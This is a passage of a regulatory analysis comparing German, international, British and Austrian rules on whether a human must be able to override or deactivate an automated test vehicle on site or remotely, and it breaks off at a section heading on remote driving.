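# On-site override and remote intervention in tests of automated vehicles: safety reasons and regulatory options

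## Deactivation, override and remote help: who can do what to a test vehicle

Automated vehicles have sensors and software that can take over steering, braking and acceleration for at least part of a journey. Before an authority approves such a vehicle for ordinary use, its developer tests it in simulation and on closed tracks, then on public roads. During the road tests, a human is usually ready to intervene. That person may sit in the vehicle, walk beside it or watch it on screens in a control room many kilometres away. They may have a steering wheel, a stop button or only a way to send the software hints. Legislators disagree about which of these arrangements are safe enough. German law requires someone at the test vehicle who can override it. Other jurisdictions allow the person to be at a distance, and some permit tests in which nobody can take over the driving.

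Suppose a small test shuttle is driving itself down a city street at 30 km/h, a little over 8 metres per second, when a cyclist rolls out of a side street 25 metres ahead. The software detects her but wrongly predicts that she will stop at the give-way line, so the shuttle keeps its speed. It will reach her path in three seconds, and whoever is supervising it needs roughly the first of those seconds to notice and react.

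If this person presses a stop button, the automated drive ends and the shuttle starts braking with nearly 17 metres left. If its stopping routine brakes hard, at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle stops after 7 metres. If the engineers chose a gentler 2 metres per second squared to keep standing passengers from falling, it reaches the cyclist's path at about 6 km/h. The person at the button cannot choose how hard the shuttle brakes or steer it around her.

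A safety driver, meaning a trained person in the test vehicle who watches the system and can take over at once, has more options. She can brake as hard as the tyres allow, steer behind the cyclist, or do both. As soon as her inputs replace the software's, the vehicle stops acting on the software's wrong prediction, but also on any correct judgement it may have made about the van coming the other way.

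Someone in a control room could send the shuttle advice to wait because the cyclist is going to cross. The software would have to receive the message, update its model of the street, compute a new path and brake, and three seconds is very little time for that. Probably nobody would have sent the message anyway, because the software had registered no uncertainty about the cyclist and had not requested help. Advice is better suited to situations such as a delivery van blocking the lane next to a solid white line that the shuttle may not cross.

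### What the human supplies and what the vehicle must still do

Deactivation is a command that ends automated driving without anyone else taking over, so the vehicle must do everything that follows. Germany's Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (Bundesministerium der Justiz und für Verbraucherschutz, 1909, version of May 2026), requires that passengers and the Technical Supervision can deactivate an autonomous vehicle at any time. The Technical Supervision is a natural person who can also approve manoeuvres for the vehicle. After deactivation, the vehicle must bring itself into a minimal risk condition, which is a standstill in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on. Finding and reaching that place still requires automated driving. If someone deactivates a vehicle because it misjudged a cyclist, it may therefore drive on for some seconds using the same sensors,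 and perhaps the same prediction software, that made the error.

In an override, a human's own steering, braking or acceleration replaces what the automated system is doing. The vehicle needs little more than working brakes, working steering and controls that give the human's input priority. When the person sits outside the vehicle and steers, brakes and accelerates it over a data link, the override becomes remote driving. This also requires cameras good enough to drive by, a connection fast enough that its delay does not use up the three seconds, and an automatic response if the connection drops.

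An automated driving system that receives remote assistance continues to drive the vehicle itself. The Law Commission, the law reform body for England and Wales, describes remote assistants in its advice to the British government, *Remote Driving* (2023), as people who give the system information and advice, while the system makes its own decisions about the safe path and performs the entire driving task. Comments on a definition for the UN's vehicle rules, recorded in the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs, similarly describe a system that needs support with tactical matters but keeps driving throughout.

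Under the German Act, a vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, as behind the delivery van, first puts itself into a minimal risk condition. It then proposes manoeuvres to the Technical Supervision and sends the data needed to judge them. The person approves one, and the vehicle carries it out. In other situations that the equipment cannot handle alone, the person may also specify a manoeuvre, which the vehicle again carries out by itself. The equipment must check any manoeuvre that comes from the Technical Supervision. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the vehicle must go into the minimal risk condition instead of performing it.

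This check distinguishes assistance from override more clearly than job titles do. If the human's decision about the cyclist conflicts with the software's, the human's prevails in an override, while the software's prevails in assistance. Assistance may well be the better arrangement for an approved vehicle with a well-tested safety check, but in a test the check itself may be faulty.

Remote braking is hard to classify. The Law Commission observed little consensus on where remote assistance ends and remote driving begins, and gave the example of a vehicle whose software steers while a distant human watches the road and applies an emergency brake if a hazard appears. It proposed a wide definition, under which a driver is anyone who steers, brakes, releases a brake or accelerates, or who monitors the road with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention. That suited a paper concerned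 with who should carry a driver's responsibilities, but it is too coarse for comparing what a person can achieve in three seconds. Pressing a button that triggers the vehicle's own stopping routine is deactivation, whereas using a pedal to set the braking force remotely while the software goes on steering is a partial override.

Official definitions have also changed over time and differ between sources. In March 2022 the British Standards Institution defined remote driving as real-time performance of the dynamic driving task, meaning the whole job of steering, controlling speed and responding to events on the road. By April 2023 the definition from BSI (2023) followed the Law Commission and covered any single part of that job. The French decree on automated road transport, which the transport ministry's directorate DGITM (2024) quotes, uses "remote intervention" for activating or deactivating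 the system, ordering, changing or interrupting a manoeuvre, acknowledging one that the system proposes, and altering the route or the stops. That list does not include manual steering, whereas the general sense of the term covers any deactivation, override or assistance from a distance. A submission on the draft UN regulation for automated driving systems, also in the GlobalAutoRegs database, counted 19 references to remote activities, of which the draft defined only one, "remote termination". A rule that requires only "remote intervention" could therefore mean a joystick for driving the vehicle or a button for approving its manoeuvres.

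Where the human is and how they intervene are separate questions. "On site" means physically at the vehicle, usually but not necessarily inside it.

| Where the human is | Deactivation | Override | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the vehicle (on site) | Stop button within reach | Steering wheel and pedals, or a joystick | Approves a manoeuvre on a screen |
| Beside the vehicle (on site) | Stop button on the bodywork or a hand-held unit | Hand-held controller | Approves a manoeuvre on a hand-held unit |
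| In a control room | Stop command over the data link | Remote driving | Remote assistance |

The middle row causes most of the confusion. Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) calls it remote driving whenever the driver is not in the driver's seat, even if they are sitting elsewhere in the vehicle or standing directly outside it. The Law Commission applied the term "beyond line-of-sight" remote driver only to people who depend on external aids to see safety-critical parts of the scene. Somebody walking next to a shuttle with a hand-held controller can see a cyclist directly and hear her shout. In this respect they are far more like the safety driver than the operator at a screen, so both count as on site here. The distinction matters in practice because many shuttles have no driver's seat.

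### The fallback, and why a test vehicle is different

The value of an override depends on what else can prevent a software error from causing a crash. The usual scale for this comes from SAE International (formerly the Society of Automotive Engineers) and runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation under all conditions in which a competent person could drive. Only the step from Level 3 to Level 4 matters here. *Autonomes Fahren* (2026), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), summarises the difference. A Level 3 system can do all the steering and speed control in certain situations, and the driver need not watch constantly but remains the fallback. When the system reaches a limit, it calls the driver back, usually with a few seconds' warning. A Level 4 system recognises its own limits and can always bring the vehicle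 to a safe state itself, for instance by stopping at the roadside.

German law follows this division and sets separate requirements for "automated" (Level 3) and "autonomous" (Level 4) vehicles. For automated vehicles, the StVG requires that the driver can manually override or deactivate the system at any time. For autonomous vehicles, it requires only that the system can be deactivated. An autonomous vehicle must drive without driver intervention or permanent monitoring, and it must reach the minimal risk condition unaided if it hits a system limit, develops a relevant fault or loses its radio link. Under the EU type-approval regulation quoted by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, a vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode may switch between them only at a standstill. Someone in the driver's seat of an approved vehicle of this type therefore could not lawfully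 take over from the software in front of our cyclist.

The new UN regulation on automated driving systems requires them to perform at least as well as a competent human driver (UN News, 2026). Before approval, manufacturers must demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials. Once they have done so, there is a case for trusting the vehicle's fallback over a startled human's reaction.

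A test vehicle is on the road partly to establish whether it can notice its own limits and stop in a sensible place. A developer may have excellent simulation results for both abilities, and the results may turn out to hold on the street, but a developer who relies on this fallback in a safety argument before the trial is assuming what the trial is meant to find out. Deactivation has the same problem, because a deactivated Level 4 vehicle uses its fallback to stop. An override avoids the problem at least in part, because the human's judgement replaces the software's. However, it depends on human attention and, where the human is remote, on a data link that may itself be part of the experiment.

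The same vehicle can reasonably face opposite rules before and after approval. The StVG requires a Technical Supervision present on site to monitor an autonomous vehicle permanently during testing, but does not require permanent monitoring once the vehicle is approved. On-site presence is one way to compensate for an unproven fallback. Others are lower speeds, simpler routes and a separately engineered emergency brake. Much of the disagreement among regulators is about how far these measures can replace a person with a steering wheel.

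### "Overridden or switched off": the international rules

The pairing of override and deactivation predates driverless shuttles. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every driver to be able to control the vehicle at all times. By 2013 this requirement raised difficulties even for ordinary assistance systems, which brake or correct the steering without the driver acting. *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), by the international carmakers' association OICA, noted the discussion about whether such systems were compatible with the Convention and offered wording to accommodate them.

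Germany, Austria, Belgium, France and Italy then proposed an amendment. The road safety forum of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), known as WP.1, adopted it on 26 March 2014, according to the United Nations' depositary notice, *Proposition d'amendements aux articles 8 and 39 de la Convention* (2014). The notice went out on 23 September 2014. Under the Convention's procedure, such an amendment passes unless a third of the parties object or ask for a conference within twelve months, and it takes effect six months after that. This one took effect on 23 March 2016, according to the Kingdom of the Netherlands' treaty record, *Amendments to Articles 8 and 39 of the Convention on Road Traffic* (2014).

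Under the new Article 8(5bis), a system that influences how a vehicle drives satisfies the driver-control rules if it either meets the international technical regulations for vehicles or "can be overridden or switched off by the driver" (English text in the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad, *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer*, 2016). The second condition is the one that matters for testing, because an experimental system will often have no approval under those regulations.

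The Convention requires only that the driver can override the system or switch it off, not both. For the assistance systems of 2014 the choice hardly mattered, because a driver who switches off lane keeping is still driving the car. But switching off a shuttle with no driver in the seat leaves nobody driving it, and whether that is safe depends on how and where it stops. A legislator who copies the old wording into a rule for driverless tests, without deciding whether to require one ability or both, leaves the main safety question open.

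The paragraph also uses the word "driver" without saying where the driver must be. WP.1 took a view on that for experiments, which appears in UNECE's *Report of the Seventy–second session* (2016), dated 19 April, less than a month after the amendment took effect. A European Union working group on automated vehicles, WG2, quotes the forum as finding that amendments to the 1949 Geneva and 1968 Vienna conventions "are not necessary for public testing of driverless vehicles". According to WG2, this holds if a person is ready and able to take control of the experimental vehicle, whether or not that person is inside it.

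This forum's reading of the two treaties establishes that they permit a remote person, but it is not evidence that a remote person is as safe as one in the seat. It also leaves "take control" undefined. The phrase most naturally means an override, though a state could try to argue that it includes a stop button. National practice at the time was loose even on the basic question of whether someone must be able to turn off the system. WG2 compared nine sets of test conditions, from the Netherlands to California, and found an explicit requirement for this in only three, though a blank entry could also mean that the group did not know.

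WP.1's formula still presupposes a person able to take control. For vehicles without any driver, eight governments, among them France, Sweden and Switzerland, proposed a further provision, Article 34bis (United Nations, 2020). Under this article, the requirement of a driver counts as met when the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with the applicable rules. The UN treaty record lists its acceptance in January 2022. WP.1 has since turned to remote management, and UNECE's *Remote activities related to driving* (2024) discusses its safety when no human driver has to be inside the vehicle. None of these texts requires a state to place the person with the controls at the vehicle. Germany's requirement of an on-site override is therefore a national choice and has to be justified on road safety grounds.

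## The case for override only on site: the German test rule

The *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (AFGBV), a 2022 ordinance on autonomous vehicles from the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the transport ministry), contains Germany's requirement. Anyone testing or developing automated or autonomous driving functions on public roads needs a test permit from the Federal Motor Transport Authority (Kraftfahrt-Bundesamt, KBA), and § 16(3) lists the conditions for getting one. Under number 5, somebody must be able to deactivate the system at any time and override it on site ("zu jeder Zeit deaktivierbar und vor Ort übersteuerbar").

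The word "and" makes the German rule stricter than the Vienna Convention, which requires only that the driver can override the system or switch it off. A German test vehicle must allow both. On the natural reading, "on site" applies only to the override, so a developer may add a stop button in a control room many kilometres away.

Number 4(c) requires the vehicle's keeper to submit a development concept explaining how someone will permanently monitor the vehicle. For automated functions (Level 3) this is a driver, and for autonomous functions (Level 4) it is a Technical Supervision present on site. The duty to actually carry out this monitoring comes from § 1i(1) of the StVG, which makes it a condition of operating a test vehicle.

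§ 1i places the Technical Supervision at the vehicle without mentioning an override, while § 16(3) no. 5 requires an on-site override but does not specify who will use it. Together, they describe a person at the vehicle who monitors it constantly and has controls within reach. Number 5 also closes a gap in the Act, because § 1i does not specify where the driver must be when a company tests an automated function. The driver's location probably seemed obvious when Parliament passed § 1i in 2021, but it is less obvious now that a separate German ordinance allows remote driving.

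### What the KBA can waive

A prototype often fails some of the rules for finished vehicles, so § 16(5) of the AFGBV gives the KBA wide powers to grant exemptions. The KBA can exempt a test vehicle from §§ 1a and 1e of the StVG, which contain the technical requirements for automated and autonomous vehicles. It can also waive the general construction and licensing regulations (StVZO) and all of the AFGBV except § 15, on data storage, and § 16, the test rule itself. The KBA therefore cannot waive the on-site override under § 16(5), however good an applicant's safety argument is. § 1i of the StVG is not on the list of exemptions either, so the Technical Supervision has to stay at the vehicle too.

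The most telling item on the list is § 1e, which sets out the StVG's requirements for the vehicle's own fallback. The KBA can approve a test of a vehicle that does not yet meet these requirements, although the applicant must still show that the vehicle reflects the state of the art with regard to them. German law thus requires a human who can override the test vehicle on site, but not a dependable fallback in the vehicle itself.

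### The duties of the Technical Supervision on site

For approved vehicles, the duties of the Technical Supervision mostly begin with a signal from the vehicle. Under § 1f(2) of the StVG, this person must decide on manoeuvres that the system proposes, deactivate the driving function as soon as the system indicates that this is necessary, evaluate the system's reports on its own condition, and contact the passengers when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition.

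None of this would help the cyclist in front of the shuttle, since the software had detected no problem. The duty of permanent monitoring covers this case by requiring the Technical Supervision to look for errors that the vehicle does not report during a test, and number 5 ensures that the vehicle lets them correct any they find. Steering a vehicle out of trouble is a driver's work. The test rule adds this task without changing the Act's definition of the Technical Supervision, which mentions only deactivating the vehicle and approving manoeuvres.

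§ 14 of the AFGBV normally requires a degree or a state technician's certificate in a field such as mechanical, electrical or aerospace engineering, training by the manufacturer, and a driving licence for the vehicle's class. It also excludes candidates with more than three penalty points. The KBA can waive § 14 for tests, but it cannot waive the requirement in § 16 that the person be on site and "reliable" with regard to technical developments in motor traffic. A developer could therefore ask to employ trained safety drivers without engineering degrees, but they would still have to be on site.

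### The ministry's reasons

The ministry needed the consent of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states (Länder), and sent it the draft in February 2022 with an explanatory memorandum (*Verordnung zur Regelung des Betriebs von Kraftfahrzeugen mit automatisierter und autonomer Fahrfunktion*, Bundesrat document 86/22, Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022). The ministry explains the override rule in three sentences on page 107. It considered it appropriate to set higher requirements for the Technical Supervision and for the monitoring of test vehicles. It wrote that an override should be possible as well as deactivation, and that the override must come only from on site, not from a distance.

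The ministry gave no further reason. The memorandum's passage on the override contains nothing about delays on the data link, hacking, reaction times, accidents or experience from the earlier tests, which the Länder had approved under general vehicle law. Any fuller rationale is therefore a reconstruction, which can show that the rule makes sense but not that its drafters had those reasons in mind.

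The memorandum also goes further than the ordinance. Suppose a shuttle has a safety driver at the wheel and a remote driving station from which a colleague can also take over. This satisfies the wording of number 5, because somebody can override the system on site. The remote station is a problem only because the ministry wrote "nur vor Ort" (only on site) in the memorandum, which helps lawyers interpret the ordinance but is not itself law. The ban on an additional remote override therefore has a weaker legal basis than the requirement for an on-site one, and it needs its own justification.

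### Rebuilding the argument

Testers cannot assume that the vehicle's fallback will work. Because it may be faulty, someone or something else must be able to drive, and of the options available during a road test, only a human has a record of driving in ordinary traffic. The exemptions in § 16(5) fit this reasoning well. Since the KBA may admit a vehicle that cannot reliably reach a minimal risk condition, it would be reckless to rely on the stop button alone.

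This establishes that a human must be able to drive, but not that the human must be at the vehicle. The argument for requiring someone on site is that a safety driver perceives the road and controls the vehicle more directly. The driver sees a cyclist through the windscreen, hears the bicycle bell and feels whether the vehicle starts to brake. The steering wheel and brake pedal act through a mechanical linkage or a cable. Someone in a control room depends on cameras, a mobile network and a computer at each end, and a fault in any of them may remove the override when it is needed.

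Engineers regard some network trouble as normal, as a dispute about approved vehicles shows. The StVG requires a "sufficiently stable" radio link to the Technical Supervision and a minimal risk condition if the link breaks. In *Simulationsbasierte Absicherung und Betriebsbereichsgenehmigung von automatisierten Fahrzeugen anhand eines praktischen Beispiels*, Fischer, Hartmann and Bahn (2025) asked how long a vehicle may drive on without a link. They supported a graded scheme from the German car industry association VDA, in which the vehicle reacts differently to a loss of under 10 seconds, of 10 to 20 seconds, and of more than 20. A gap of a few seconds may be tolerable if a person only occasionally approves a manoeuvre, but not if that person is supposed to override the shuttle. At 30 km/h the vehicle covers 83 metres in 10 seconds, and the cyclist was 25 metres away.

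On-site control has less of an advantage if the vehicle steers and brakes entirely by electronics. A joystick on board needs no mobile network, but its signals may still pass through the computer whose software is under test. Number 5 does not require a mechanical connection or a separate circuit. The KBA can require either as a condition of a permit, because § 1i(2) of the StVG allows it to add whatever terms are needed for safe operation. Without such a condition, the on-site rule guarantees a good view of the road and a short connection to the controls, but not that the override will still work if the computer crashes.

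The argument so far supports requiring an on-site override. It does not explain why the ministry also wanted to exclude remote override but not remote deactivation. The best explanation is that a mistaken steering command does much more harm than a mistaken stop.

If someone in the control room presses the stop button for the wrong vehicle, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h brakes for no reason. A car 15 metres behind at the same speed, whose driver takes a second to react and then brakes equally hard, stops with more than 6 metres to spare. A standing passenger may fall, but engineers set the braking force in advance and can choose a gentle one. The AFGBV limits acceleration in normal operation to 2.4 metres per second squared for vehicles with standing or unbelted passengers. A stop command is also simple because it is either present or absent, and engineers can make the vehicle treat a lost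 connection as a stop command.

A remote steering command may be wrong, perhaps because it was meant for another vehicle or based on a frozen picture. If the shuttle has 40 centimetres of free space on each side of its lane and the command turns it 10 degrees off course at 30 km/h, it moves sideways at about 1.4 metres per second and crosses the lane marking in less than a third of a second. There may be a lorry or a pavement full of people on the other side. If the connection fails halfway through a bend, there is no harmless default, because both keeping the last steering angle and straightening the wheels can be wrong.

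A safety driver on board cannot always correct a wrong steering command from a remote colleague. She needs roughly a second to notice and react, and by then the shuttle has left its lane. Adding a remote override to an on-site one therefore adds a way to cause a crash that the person on site cannot always prevent. The same applies to a remote command to accelerate or release the brakes.

The asymmetry has limits, because a stop on a level crossing or across tram tracks can be as dangerous as a swerve. Speed also matters. At a walking pace of 5 km/h, the same 10-degree error takes about 1.7 seconds to carry the shuttle over the marking, which gives someone on board or alongside a fair chance to intervene. The case against an additional remote override is therefore strong at 30 km/h but rather weak at 5 km/h, and the ministry did not distinguish between speeds.

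The on-site requirement also stays the same throughout a test. A permit normally runs for up to four years, and the KBA extends it by two years at a time if the conditions are still met and the test has gone well. By the sixth year, a developer may have good evidence that the vehicle stops safely by itself, which would largely remove the first premise of the argument. But § 16 does not provide for relaxing the requirement in response to such evidence.

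The permit conditions could at least produce evidence on whether the override is worth having. Developers must supply data on how often and for how long they activate and deactivate the system, and on approved manoeuvres, stored faults, weather, speed and acceleration. The list is open-ended but does not include overrides as a separate item, so the KBA may learn how often a system was deactivated but not how often a human steered the vehicle away from a collision.

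### Why an approved vehicle may have its supervisor in a control room

Once the KBA has approved an autonomous vehicle, the Technical Supervision no longer has to be nearby. In the memorandum, the Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr gave a control centre as an example of the premises that the keeper must provide. It listed monitors that show the vehicle's surroundings, equipment for talking to passengers and other road users, clear signals when a decision is due, and input devices for approving a manoeuvre or sending the vehicle into a minimal risk condition, but not a steering wheel.

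Even after a vehicle is approved, the AFGBV does not give its remote supervisor an override. The difference after approval is greater confidence in the fallback.

Even then, manual driving must take place on site, although people may give decisions from a distance. If a defect has sent an approved vehicle into a minimal risk condition, § 14(3) of the AFGBV requires the Technical Supervision to take over the driving manually until the defect is repaired. They must follow the rules for manual operation in Annex 1, which require the driver to be in a seat in the vehicle or within a few metres of it.

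### Six metres

The ordinance does not define "on site". The best clue is in the rules for manual operation in Annex 1 no. 4 of the AFGBV. If the manual controls work only up to walking speed, the person driving may stand outside and use a remote control in the vehicle's immediate vicinity. They may be at most 6 metres away in a straight line, and the manufacturer must enforce this limit by technical means. For manual driving above walking speed, the vehicle must have a driver's seat.

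These requirements apply to approved vehicles, and the KBA can waive them for a test, so 6 metres is a guide to the meaning of "on site", not its legal limit. But the combination of distance and speed is sensible, because somebody 6 metres from a vehicle moving at walking pace can see what is around it, keep up on foot and reach it within seconds. The hand-held unit may well use radio, but only over a few metres and without a public network.

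A person on the pavement can stay within 6 metres of a vehicle only at low speed. A shuttle at 30 km/h is more than 6 metres past them after about 0.7 seconds, so an attendant who is to override it at that speed has to be on board. It is harder to decide whether the driver of a chase car counts as on site. They are in the same street and see the same traffic, but their commands would travel by radio, the test vehicle would block part of their view, and staying within 6 metres at 30 km/h would mean following at a dangerous gap of 0.7 seconds. If the rule is meant to ensure direct perception and a control that needs no network, a chase car achieves only part of that purpose, and a control room around the corner achieves none of it.

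### The U-Shift: a vehicle with nowhere to sit

The rule is a serious obstacle for the U-Shift, a vehicle that the German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing. Its driverless platform, the driveboard, carries interchangeable capsules for passengers or freight and can swap them during operation. According to plans that Fischer and colleagues presented in November 2025, a trial combining public transport and deliveries is due to begin in 2027 in Schwarzer Berg, a district of Braunschweig. The driveboard is the part that needs approval, and it has no driver's workplace, which Fischer and colleagues identified as a conflict with § 16(3) no. 5.

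The wording requires an override but not a seat, so an attendant with a joystick might ride in the passenger capsule when one is fitted. To go faster than walking pace, the shuttle would then need an exemption from the seat requirement in Annex 1, which the KBA could grant. When the platform carries freight or has no capsule, the attendant would have nowhere to ride. They could walk alongside, but this would limit the speed to a few kilometres per hour.

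Fischer and colleagues proposed that the KBA, the Land authority and a technical inspection service accompany the project together, and they named two ways forward. One is to run the trial with a U-Shift fitted with a driver's workplace. This satisfies the rule, but the added cab takes up space, adds weight and may block sensors, so results from the modified vehicle do not automatically carry over to the one DLR wants to operate.

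The other proposal is an individual approval with an exemption under § 70 of the StVZO, which would make the project dependent on the authorities of individual Länder. Such an exemption can waive construction rules that a platform without a cab cannot meet, but not the on-site override requirement, which is not in the StVZO. Unless DLR can place an attendant with working controls at the bare platform, the added workplace is the only one of the two proposals that solves the problem.

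### What changed in 2026

The federal legislature has since revised the test rules but left the on-site requirement unchanged. In April 2025, the Bundesrat (2025) objected to an early version of the bill because the KBA accepted research into public acceptance or effects on road infrastructure as a test purpose only if the applicant also meant to develop the vehicle's functions further. It also wanted the KBA itself to be able to grant exemptions from the StVZO, and it asked for test permits to be opened to vehicles without a prior individual or type approval, because § 16(3) is written for developers who add automation to an approved vehicle, which excludes vehicles designed as driverless from the start.

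The Bundesrat did not ask for any change to the override rule. Its draft would have renumbered number 5 as number 4 and kept the text. It also quoted and agreed with the memorandum's remarks on the KBA's role, which directly follow the sentence against remote override. The Länder therefore had the on-site rule in front of them and did not object, though this does not prove that they supported it.

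The government reintroduced the bill in January 2026 as *Entwurf eines Fünften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und anderer straßenverkehrsrechtlicher Vorschriften* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The bill changed only the opening words of § 1i, which now covers vehicles for the "testing or development" of driving functions instead of the testing of development stages. The transport committee's recommendation, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verkehrsausschusses* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2026), made the same change in § 16 and added the StVZO to the rules that the KBA may waive, but left § 16(3) unchanged.

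These amendments became law with the Act of 12 May 2026 and partly help projects like the U-Shift. The KBA can now grant StVZO exemptions for a test itself, which should reduce the dependence on individual Länder. But the vehicle still needs a prior approval and an override on site. The legislature did not adopt the Bundesrat's request on prior approval.

A later government bill of 14 August 2026 to cut bureaucracy in transport, Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zum Bürokratierückbau im Verkehrsbereich* (2026), would not change § 1i StVG or the AFGBV, although the digital industry association Bitkom has called for a reform of the test rules. The bill's amendments to the StVG concern online vehicle registration and a keeper's duty to check driving licences.

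The government also said it was preparing ordinances in parallel with this bill, and an ordinance would be enough to change number 5. Under § 1j of the StVG, the transport ministry can change the conditions for test permits with the Bundesrat's consent, and can create exemptions from the Act for test purposes. For tests of novel vehicle control devices, it can allow exceptions from the AFGBV without that consent and may delegate this power to the KBA. The on-site override requirement therefore binds anyone applying to the KBA today, but the ministry could relax it without a new Act of Parliament.

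## The case for letting a remote person override

According to the UK government's *Code of Practice* (2023), a trial vehicle needs a driver or operator, inside or outside the vehicle, who is "ready, able, and willing to resume control". DLR's U-Shift has no place for a driver, but that would not by itself rule out a road trial in Britain, because the operator could sit in a control room.

Supporters of this rule judge a safety arrangement by what the person can do rather than where they sit. A remote operator who sees a cyclist as early as a safety driver would, and can brake just as hard, protects the cyclist equally well, while a safety driver looking at a phone provides no protection. The UN forum WP.1 took a similar view in 2016, when it accepted test vehicles with a person outside the vehicle who could take control.

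The British rule also lets developers test a vehicle that has no driver's seat without adding a cab. The UK government calls the people who oversee such tests "safety operators".

All this assumes that the remote person can do what a safety driver can. That depends on the data link, the workstation and the person, so it matters who sets the conditions for them and who checks compliance. Britain leaves most of this to the developer. Germany has put detailed conditions into law, but they apply to remote driving, not to tests of automated functions.

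### Britain: developers assess their own remote control

Developers in Britain need no permit and pay no surety bond for a road trial, but they do need a roadworthy vehicle, insurance and a suitable person in control. On public roads, this person must hold a licence for the type of vehicle and have a full view of the road ahead. They should also monitor the traffic and the vehicle's systems, so that they can take over even if the software does not prompt them to, as in the case of the cyclist. They must be able to override the software, so a stop button alone is not enough. In public places that are not roads, the vehicle needs at least an emergency stop if its top speed is no more than 15 mph (24 km/h).

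Developers have to assure themselves that a remote-control system provides the same level of safety as a driver inside the vehicle. The UK government recommends real-time two-way links, backup systems, warnings and a full risk assessment. Operators need training in handling a lost connection and latency, which is the time an event at the vehicle takes to appear on the remote screen plus the time the operator's command takes to reach the vehicle. Developers should also know the network coverage on their route and consider that the network provider may throttle their connection.

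The Code gives no figures for any of this, including acceptable latency, and no authority has to approve the remote control before the trial starts. Instead, developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the trial is safe, and the government recommends that they publish a shortened version. They should also inform the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles, a government unit, but do not need its consent. The main sanction is that a failure to follow the Code may count against the developer in court after an accident.

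A standard of equal safety can be stricter than a numerical limit. A delay that is acceptable elsewhere may be too long on a street full of cyclists, and a conscientious developer would have to conclude that remote control is unsuitable there. But the standard is hard to verify because serious crashes are rare in a small trial. A developer can hardly prove from its own record that its remote operators prevent as many of them as safety drivers would.

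The Code recommends recording latency, remote commands and every intervention by the safety driver or operator, with timestamps, at a rate of at least ten times a second. If British developers shared these records, researchers could use them to compare remote operators with safety drivers on similar routes.

The government last updated the Code in November 2023, before Parliament passed the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Act creates an authorisation scheme for self-driving vehicles in regular use. It treats a vehicle as travelling autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. Trials under the Code always have somebody monitoring in this way, so the Act's main scheme is not aimed at them. As of June 2025, the Department for Transport planned to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. The Code calls trials in which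 nobody can take over "advanced trials" and refers their developers to the government.

### Austria: outside the vehicle, but close to it

Austria's rules are much closer to the German position than to the British one, although Austria also lets the operator leave the vehicle in some tests. The transport ministry's *Federal Ordinance of 13 May 2022 on Automated Driving* (BMK, 2022, English version) lists the permitted types of test and generally requires the driver to take the driver's place. In a presentation of 25 June 2026, *Testantrag nach AutomatFahrV*, AustriaTech, the federal agency that handles applications, confirmed the rule that the operator must occupy the driver's seat and be able to take over in an emergency.

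The presentation lists three exceptions: automated parking, automated working machines and automated protection vehicles, which shield roadworks. In these tests the operator may be outside the vehicle but must stay in the immediate vicinity, have an overview of the traffic and be able to intervene in the steering at any time. Parking tests are limited to 10 km/h. The other two types of vehicle may go up to 20 km/h, but only up to 10 km/h with the operator outside (§ 9b of the ordinance and § 9c in gesetzefinden.at's *Automatisiertes Fahren Verordnung*). An operator on foot would have to run to keep up with a vehicle moving at 10 km/h.

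The ordinance is less consistent about what the operator must do in a critical situation. In passenger shuttle tests, the driver must immediately press an emergency device that deactivates the system. In motorway tests, the driver must also resume driving immediately. This difference makes some sense because stopping in a motorway lane is far more dangerous than stopping a shuttle in town, but a stop may still come too late for our cyclist.

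AustriaTech's non-binding *Code of Practice* (2022) is stricter, requiring that the operator be able to override the automated systems at all times. Yet its definition of "operator" also covers someone who can stop the vehicle but can take over manually only once it has stopped. Other staff may support the operator by monitoring displays or watching the traffic, but the Code assigns the override to the operator alone, so a test manager in a control room would not satisfy this requirement.

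The ordinance requires a driver on board even when remote driving is being tested. The Austrian defence ministry may test remotely operated military vehicles on public roads only with a driver in each vehicle, which lets engineers study the data link without relying on it for safety.

Austria is preparing to relax its position. In April 2026 the mobility ministry announced amendments that would allow "driverless driving under supervision" in tests (BMIMI's *Hanke* names automated buses in regular service by 2030 as one goal). A ministerial draft on the Austrian Parliament's website, *Bundesgesetz, mit dem das Kraftfahrgesetz 1967 geändert wird (42. KFG-Novelle)*, would let the minister revoke a test certificate or suspend further drives after an accident. As of 16 July 2026, the amended ordinance was soon to go out for consultation, according to the upper house's record (Austrian Parliament,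 2026). "Under supervision" could mean a remote driver or merely someone with a stop button, so Austria's rules could end up matching Britain's or being much looser.

### Germany's ordinance on remote driving

Since 1 December 2025, German law has allowed people to drive cars, vans, buses and lorries on public roads from a remote workstation. The legal basis is the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), or StVFernLV, which expires on 30 November 2030. The ministry's earlier draft, *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (BMDV, 2024), described it as a five-year trial that could be extended once by five years. Each vehicle keeper must therefore have an independent research project evaluate the effects on traffic safety and on the remote drivers, with a final report after 36 months.

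A keeper needs two approvals before registering the vehicle. The KBA issues an operating licence for the vehicle, the remote equipment and the workstation as one system. The vehicle must already have an ordinary approval, and it must still meet the usual safety requirements once the remote equipment is added. The competent authority of the Land then approves the area of operation. It has to check critical places such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings, where the radio signal may be weak.

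The Land authority can also require a safety driver for an initial period, or prohibit passengers or freight. A keeper can so start with someone in the vehicle and continue without them once the system has proved reliable. The German rule for testing automated functions does not provide for this transition.

#### Two tenths of a second

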